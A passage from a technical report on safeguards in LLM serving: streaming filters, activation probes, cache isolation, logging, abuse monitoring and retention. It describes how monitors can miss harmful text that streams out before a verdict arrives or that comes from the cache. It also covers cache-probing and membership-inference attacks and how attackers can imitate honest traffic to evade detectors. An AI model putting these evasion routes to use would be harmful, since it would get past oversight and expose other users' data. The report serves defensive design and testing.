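| Microsoft, default | After the filter has checked the buffered text | The stream stops before the text arrives | Replies appear later and in larger pieces |
| Microsoft, Asynchronous Filter | Immediately | The stream stops, with a signal within about 1,000 characters of the violation | The user may already have the text |
| Amazon, synchronous (default) | After the guardrail has scanned one or more chunks | The guardrail acts before the text arrives | Each chunk waits for its scan |
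| Amazon, asynchronous | Immediately | The guardrail blocks later chunks | Earlier chunks may contain inappropriate text, and the guardrail cannot mask personal data |

A window of 1,000 characters holds about 170 English words, which is enough for a full paragraph of instructions and far longer than a 16-digit card number. The application can delete the text from the screen when the signal arrives, but by then a user may have read or copied it, or a program may have acted on it.

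Microsoft promises to defend customers against some copyright claims, but in the faster mode, that promise may not cover text that the filter flags as protected material only after delivery. In both modes, customers pay for the tokens the model generated before the filter stopped it.

The size of the buffer determines how long the user waits and how often the filter runs. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default of 50 characters per check for its AI agents, and a larger interval means fewer checks but bigger pieces of text. According to Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, the documentation for a gateway that calls Amazon's filters, collecting more tokens before each check reduces the number of calls but can delay a rejection. Kong's policy checks only the user's input by default, so an operator must change a setting to have it check replies.

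Activation probes can reduce the need to choose between streaming text immediately and holding it for a safety check. The hidden states for a token exist before the server sends it, so a probe inside the engine can check the token in time without a buffer. SingProbe does this at every step with less than 0.5% overhead. A service could then stream most replies immediately and hold back only those the probe flags until a slower text monitor has checked them. The probe's false-alarm rate would determine how often harmless replies were delayed.

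Most safety benchmarks can't show how well a monitor would work while a reply is still streaming, because they label only the complete reply. A monitor could pass one even if it detected the harm only at the last sentence. Ant Group's SingStreamBench instead measures whether a monitor raises no alarm during the harmless beginning of a reply and flags harmful content promptly when it starts.

### Stored replies that skip a fresh check

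A response cache returns a stored reply without running the model, so an activation probe has no hidden states to read for either the new question or the reply. A text monitor can still check both, but only if the server sends them through it. If the server returns stored replies without doing so, users receive text that the monitor last checked when the model wrote it, or never checked if the monitor was off at the time.

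An old verdict may also be wrong for a new request. The provider may have tightened its rules since then, or the reply may suit one customer's product but not another's, such as a learning app for children. A semantic cache can also return a reply that the filter checked as an answer to a different question. For example, the maximum dose of a painkiller is harmless information when the question is about adults. If the cache returns it to a parent who asked about a small child, a filter that reads only the reply will not flag it. An attacker can mislead users in the same way by planting poisoned entries in the cache.

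Checking the new question together with the stored reply restores coverage for text monitors. This adds one filter call per cache hit, which can take longer than the few milliseconds of the cache lookup but usually takes far less time than generating a new reply. If this is too slow, an operator can store the filter's verdict with the reply, along with the version of the rules and the customer policy that applied. The server would then reuse the reply only when both still match, so every change to the rules would turn the affected entries into cache misses. A stored verdict is not enough for semantic caches, because the reply may not be safe as an answer to the new question.

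## Where should safeguards and logs sit in the serving stack?

A safeguard can act only on information that reaches its layer. A probe in the engine has access to the model's hidden states but not to the customer's requests from previous days. Someone reviewing the logs a day later can find a pattern across several requests, but only after the replies have been sent.

| Layer | Information available | What it can stop in time | Information it lacks |
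|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Account, request rate, full prompt | The whole request, before the model runs | Whether the prompt will hit the cache; who is behind a shared account |
| Router | Server load, likely cache contents, available models | A request to the wrong model, or a fallback with weaker isolation | Trust boundaries, unless the gateway passes them on |
| Scheduler and cache manager | Salts, cache hits, memory held by each request | Reuse between trust domains; one tenant filling the memory | Whether a text is secret; whether two accounts belong to one person |
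| Engine | Hidden states of newly computed tokens | The next token | The customer's earlier requests; states of cached tokens, unless the operator stores them |
| Output stream | Text of the reply, size and timing of packets | Text the server has not yet sent | Other conversations by the same person |
| Offline review | Many requests over days or weeks | Later requests | Anything the other layers did not record |

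Refusing a request at the gateway wastes the least computation, because no GPU has worked on it yet. The gateway also has to make up for weak access control in the engine. According to vLLM's *Security*, setting an API key protects only some of the engine's web endpoints. Others stay open, including some that run the model, pause it or replace its weights. The guide therefore recommends a reverse proxy, a server in front of the engine that passes on only approved kinds of requests and adds authentication, rate limits and logging. Anyone who can reach the engine by another route can bypass these controls, and the gateway won't log their requests.

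A gateway that only counts requests can also underestimate the work they cause. By default, vLLM allows up to 16,384 separate replies per request. The guide suggests a limit such as 64 or 128 for public services.

The router can enforce a rule that a retry never uses weaker isolation than the first attempt. Sun and colleagues tested this with five relay programs, using a local stand-in for the provider and giving each of two customers an exclusive credential. When they made one credential fail, that customer received an error and never used the other's credential, and the other customer was unaffected. In a separate simulation of 50,000 request histories with many kinds of failure, enforcing the same rule meant refusing about a sixth of the cases. The simulation contained far more failures than normal traffic would, but it shows that strict isolation reduces availability somewhat.

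The cache manager is the last layer that can prevent one tenant's request from reusing another's cache entry. A salt can keep tenants' entries separate, but it does not protect them in transit between machines. vLLM sends cached keys and values over the internal network unencrypted by default, so operators have to put these machines on an isolated network.

### Who should supply the isolation key

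Keeping caches apart requires deciding which requests may share entries and enforcing that decision at every lookup and write. Sun and Xiao argue that the decision belongs to whichever layer has the information to distinguish the users who need protection from one another. A provider distinguishes customers only by account, but these users may share an account, for example as customers of one relay or teams within one company. Sun and Xiao therefore recommend that providers accept an isolation key from the layer that can distinguish these users, and that the engine use the key as a cache salt.

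vLLM's interface already works this way, but salting is optional, and requests without a salt all share entries with one another. The guide tells operators to treat the salt as a secret and to use long random values instead of user names or account numbers, which an attacker could guess.

The guide's examples show the client setting the salt, while Sun and colleagues want relays to ignore any value that a customer supplies. A customer who picks a random value and keeps it secret protects their own entries. But a relay can't rely on every customer to do so, and a customer can't be sure that the value will reach the provider. When the researchers let customers choose different values, four of the five relay programs kept the customers apart. The fifth, LiteLLM, dropped the value on the tested path.

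vLLM also lets clients attach their own identifiers to images and videos, so that the engine doesn't have to hash large files again. The engine treats files with the same identifier as the same file, so if two customers use one identifier for different pictures, the second customer can receive a reply about the first customer's picture. The guide recommends random identifiers, with a salt as extra protection. However, it describes the salt as separating only the prefix cache, one of three caches that use these identifiers.

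#### Relays

As Sun and colleagues propose, a relay can supply a salt for each customer it authenticates. Any second relay has to pass that salt on unchanged.

The provider also has to allow for careless or dishonest relays. It can combine the relay's salt with the identity of the account that the provider itself authenticated, much as Tinfoil's router does. A relay that drops or reuses salts then exposes its own customers to one another, but it cannot produce a salt that matches another account's.

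#### Teams within one company

Suppose the law firm from the earlier example has two teams that must not learn about each other's clients. The firm's document system should supply the isolation key, because it has the case number. The provider sees only one account for the firm, and the firm's gateway can identify each lawyer, but a lawyer may work on several cases. The gateway can check that the lawyer is allowed to work on the case in question.

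A key for each case also lets the lawyers on that case share cached text. If ten of them ask about the same 20,000-token contract while it stays in the cache, the engine processes those 20,000 tokens once. With a key for each lawyer, it would process the contract ten times, for a total of 200,000 tokens. vLLM's guide likewise suggests one salt for a group whose members may benefit from one another's cached text.

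If the engine does not accept a salt, the application can put an identifier in the prompt. NVIDIA's *Structuring Applications to Secure the KV Cache* recommends placing it after the system prompt and before any documents or user input. Everything after the identifier then differs between users, while the system prompt stays shared and therefore detectable. NVIDIA says the identifier should be hard to guess but need not be secret. This is safe only if users cannot write that part of the prompt.

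The same article explains that the application is often the right place to draw the boundary, because the engine receives the user's question and any added text as one sequence of tokens and can't identify which parts are sensitive. In its example, a travel assistant adds the date and local events to each user's question. A cache hit on the date could show when somebody else asked the question. If the application fetches documents according to a user's role, a hit could expose information that the user never typed.

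### What a useful record contains

Serving engines already produce logs, but mostly for performance. According to Yu and colleagues, the logs of vLLM and NVIDIA's Triton server cover processor and memory use, errors and system operations. These logs do not show whether one customer's request reused another's cache entry.

An overall cache hit rate does not show this either. Sun and colleagues point out that a hit rate cannot show which component merged two customers' identities. A miss is just as ambiguous, because isolation may be working, a relay may have rejected the caching feature, or the request may have taken a different route. They ask providers to report the first five items in the table. The last three are inferences from failures described in earlier sections.

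| Item | What it shows | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Final account | Whose credentials reached the provider | Sun and colleagues |
| Namespace or salt | Which requests could share entries | Sun and colleagues |
| Cache or pool partition | Which part of a pool served the request | Sun and colleagues |
| Cache formation | Whether the request created an entry that others could reuse | Sun and colleagues |
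| Retry or fallback route | Whether a later attempt took a different path | Sun and colleagues |
| Model and server configuration | Which system wrote the reply | Inference from Anthropic's misrouting in 2025 |
| Version, verdict and finishing time of each safety check | Whether the check finished before the user received the text | Inference from filters that run while text streams |
| Number of prompt tokens the probe scored | How much of the prompt the probe covered | Inference from the effect of prefix caching on probes |

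A log should record each attempt separately, not just the final result. Suppose a relay sends a request with the correct salt, the provider returns an error, and the relay retries through an adapter that drops the salt. The customer gets a good reply and a log of final results records a success, so only an entry for the second attempt would show that the salt was missing. Sun and colleagues also note that a request can look up cache entries under one identity and write them under another, so the log should record both identities.

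No single layer has all these items. The router has the fallback route, the cache manager has the cache formation, and the output stream has the time text left the server. The gateway can assign each request a random number, and each layer can log its items under that number.

None of the items in the table requires the text of the prompt. Adding the labels of the cache blocks would let an operator trace exactly which entries a request reused, but those labels are hashes of the text. Without a secret salt, anyone with the log and a copy of the merger agreement could compute the agreement's labels and search the log for them. This membership inference would require no timing measurements and would work long after the cache entry had disappeared. A secret salt prevents this only if the operator keeps it out of the log.

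### Abuse monitoring behind a relay

Some misuse is visible only when a reviewer considers several requests together. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and, in a later one, ask about remote access or what security tools can detect. Together, the questions may point to a planned cyberattack.

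This kind of review works best if each account represents one person or organisation. Suppose that in a given month 1% of a relay's customers ask about software weaknesses for innocent reasons, and 1% ask about remote access. If the two are independent, one customer in 10,000 asks about both. But if 1,000 customers share an account, the chance that none of them asks about software weaknesses is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.004%

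and the same is true of remote access. The account will almost certainly show both questions every month, so the combination reveals nothing about any one customer.

A relay that spreads requests over a pool of accounts creates the opposite problem. If it picks one of ten accounts at random for each request, two requests from the same person land on the same account only 10% of the time. Enforcement is also difficult because suspending a relay's account to stop one attacker cuts off everyone else who uses it.

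The relay could give the provider a stable pseudonym for each customer. The salt that Sun and colleagues propose is a poor substitute, because it changes with the model, the provider and the policy version. A provider that used the salt for abuse monitoring could not link requests that one person sent to two different models. The provider would need a separate identifier and would have to trust the relay to assign it honestly, but a relay that breaks the provider's terms has good reason to hide its customers. Sun and colleagues report that in August 2026, OpenAI's terms let customers build products on its API but prohibited selling API keys, and Anthropic's terms restricted resale without its approval.

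Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a policy for its most capable models, authorises a version of this arrangement by allowing certain products built on Claude to offer temporary zero data retention to their own business customers. Anthropic still applies its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems to this traffic, but exempts these customers from its usual storage and later review. The product's operator is then best placed to look for patterns across requests, because it can tell its customers apart.

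### The case against keeping more

Abuse logs are themselves a serious privacy risk. An attacker who succeeds with a cache attack usually learns whether someone sent a certain text, but one who steals an abuse log can get the text itself, the reply and the account. Logs are also kept for weeks, whereas a cached prefix may expire within minutes.

OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and they may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Approved customers can have their content excluded through Zero Data Retention or Modified Abuse Monitoring. Anthropic has a stricter policy for covered models, which it introduced on June 9, 2026 for organisations that had zero data retention. Anthropic already kept data from its consumer plans, so those did not change.

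| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Cached prefixes | At least 30 minutes by default on recent models | Five minutes by default, renewed by each use |
| Abuse logs | Up to 30 days by default | At least 30 days by default for Fable and Mythos models |
| Reasons to keep data longer | Law, or protection of its services or other people | Law, or a safety investigation |
| Zero data retention | Available to approved API customers, including for frontier models | Temporary option for eligible customers on Fable models; earlier models keep their existing terms |
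| Monitoring with customer-controlled storage | Private Safety Processing, previewed in August 2026 | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in phases from autumn 2026 |

CX Today's *Fable 5's Double Exposure* reported in June 2026 that Anthropic could keep interactions flagged by its safety classifiers for up to two years. The text of these conversations could therefore remain exposed for much longer than the 30-day figure suggests.

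Both companies say they look beyond single requests because an attack can span several. According to Axios, Anthropic wrote in a risk report that it expected the 30-day rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, but considered it essential against such attacks. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing checks for zero-retention customers look at each interaction separately. They would therefore miss an attack like the one in Houze's example if each question looked harmless.

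OpenAI's proposed solution, Private Safety Processing, leaves the text on infrastructure the customer controls, or stores it with OpenAI under encryption keys only the customer has. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions and send OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. The customer receives the full alert and can share the text, for example to appeal a suspension. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review and legal reporting, even under zero retention.

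The two approaches have since become more similar. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's customers will also be able to keep monitoring data in their own cloud. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options. Anthropic doesn't charge for the service, but customers pay their cloud provider to store and move the data.

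Customer-controlled storage reduces what an intruder at the provider could steal. But it also means that a customer suspected of misuse controls the evidence. How well such a system works depends on whether its automated checks run before the customer can delete or alter that evidence. OpenAI's announcement does not address this or give any detection rates. OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical paper in September 2026.

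Logs can also leak information through the parts that customers receive. Reported counts of cached tokens made it possible to recover eight unknown words through a relay. Showing customers the cache partition of each request would help them audit their provider, but it would also let an attacker see which accounts share a cache with theirs. Partition data is therefore safer with the operator and its auditors than in the responses sent to every customer. For usage and billing, Sun and colleagues suggest delayed totals that cover groups of customers and do not depend on the state of the cache.

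### Detecting cache probing

NVIDIA recommends monitoring for repeated, nearly identical prompts, along with rate limits. This could catch many reconstruction attempts, but membership inference may require testing a document only once.

Near-duplicate prompts are also normal in business traffic. If a thousand users of one coding agent connect through the same relay account, their prompts all start with the same instructions and can closely resemble an attacker's guesses.

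Sun and Xiao make a more general argument about attackers who imitate honest customers. Suppose some customers regularly send batches of long documents to classify, and an attacker hides a test in a similar batch that differs from theirs only in content. A detector that uses timing, length, settings and account details, but not content or cache hits, must then flag the honest customers as often as the attacker. The argument assumes that the attacker knows what such traffic looks like and has accounts that fit the pattern, so a detector can still catch attackers who imitate it poorly.

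A detector could also use cache hits. But if the provider refuses a request because it would hit another customer's entry, an attacker can learn from the refusal that the text is in the cache.

Even a fairly accurate detector would mostly flag innocent customers, because attackers are rare. Suppose ten of 100,000 accounts are probing the cache, and a detector catches nine of them but wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. That produces about 500 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of the flagged accounts are attackers. These flags can help investigators decide where to look, but they are weak grounds for automatic suspension. Separate salts protect customers even if no one identifies the attackers.

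### Why replaying a request may not settle a dispute

An investigator who wants to know why a model gave a harmful answer may resend the logged request, but batch-dependent rounding can change the reply. Adding monitoring for the replay can also change it. Yu and colleagues tested their collection tool on a small Qwen model. Most of the tool's collection points left the output identical bit for bit, but copying the query and key vectors changed it slightly at 16-bit precision because it prevented the software from merging some operations.

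The log should therefore preserve evidence of the original reply. For a customer with zero retention, the provider could store a hash of the reply, computed with a secret key, while the customer keeps the text. In a dispute, the customer could present the text and the provider could check it against the hash. Short replies are easy to guess, and without the secret key, anyone with the log could test guesses against the hash. This proposal is an inference from the retention terms, and neither company documents such a feature.

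### Testing the placement

An operator can check isolation by using two of its own accounts to run the cached-token test that Sun and colleagues used on relays. The researchers advise listing every endpoint, model alias, credential pool, retry, fallback and second relay. For each of these, the operator should check that the second account gets no cache hit, that customers can still reuse their own entries, that a forged salt does not work, and that a failure does not remove the salt.

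One clean result is weak evidence when a relay uses a pool. If it picks one of ten credentials at random for each account in every test, the two accounts share a credential only 10% of the time. The chance of finding the problem in n tests is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

so it takes 29 tests to reach 95%. If the relay keeps each account on the same credential, repeating the test with the same two accounts adds nothing, and the operator needs new pairs.

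Token counts do not reveal every leak. Sun and Xiao recommend checking everything that ordinary accounts can observe afterwards, including the timing of their other requests. A leak may also make a request slower instead of faster. In some models that mix two kinds of attention, vLLM splits the prefill at the point where another account's cached text ends. A request that gets no cache hit then takes 11 to 25 milliseconds longer, so a test that looks only for faster replies would miss the leak.

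An operator can also set up a permanent check for cache leaks. Sun and colleagues suggest putting a unique random marker in a confidential prompt and testing whether the marked text appears in a cache where it should never be.

Monitors need tests with production settings, including prefix caching. A simple measure is

coverage = (newly scored tokens + cached tokens with a valid stored score) / all prompt tokens

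For the support assistant's prompt, valid stored scores would raise coverage from 31% to 100%. To check that the stored scores are right, the operator can put a passage that the probe normally flags near the start of a long prompt and send the prompt twice. The first request misses the cache and the second hits it, and the probe should give nearly the same score both times.

The operator should repeat this test on every fallback route and at peak load, when some collection systems drop data to keep the model running. For streamed replies, the operator should also measure how often the monitor's verdict arrives before the harmful text leaves the server. If a monitor flags all 50 harmful test replies but 10 of the verdicts arrive too late, its detection rate is 100%, yet users receive harmful text in 20% of cases.
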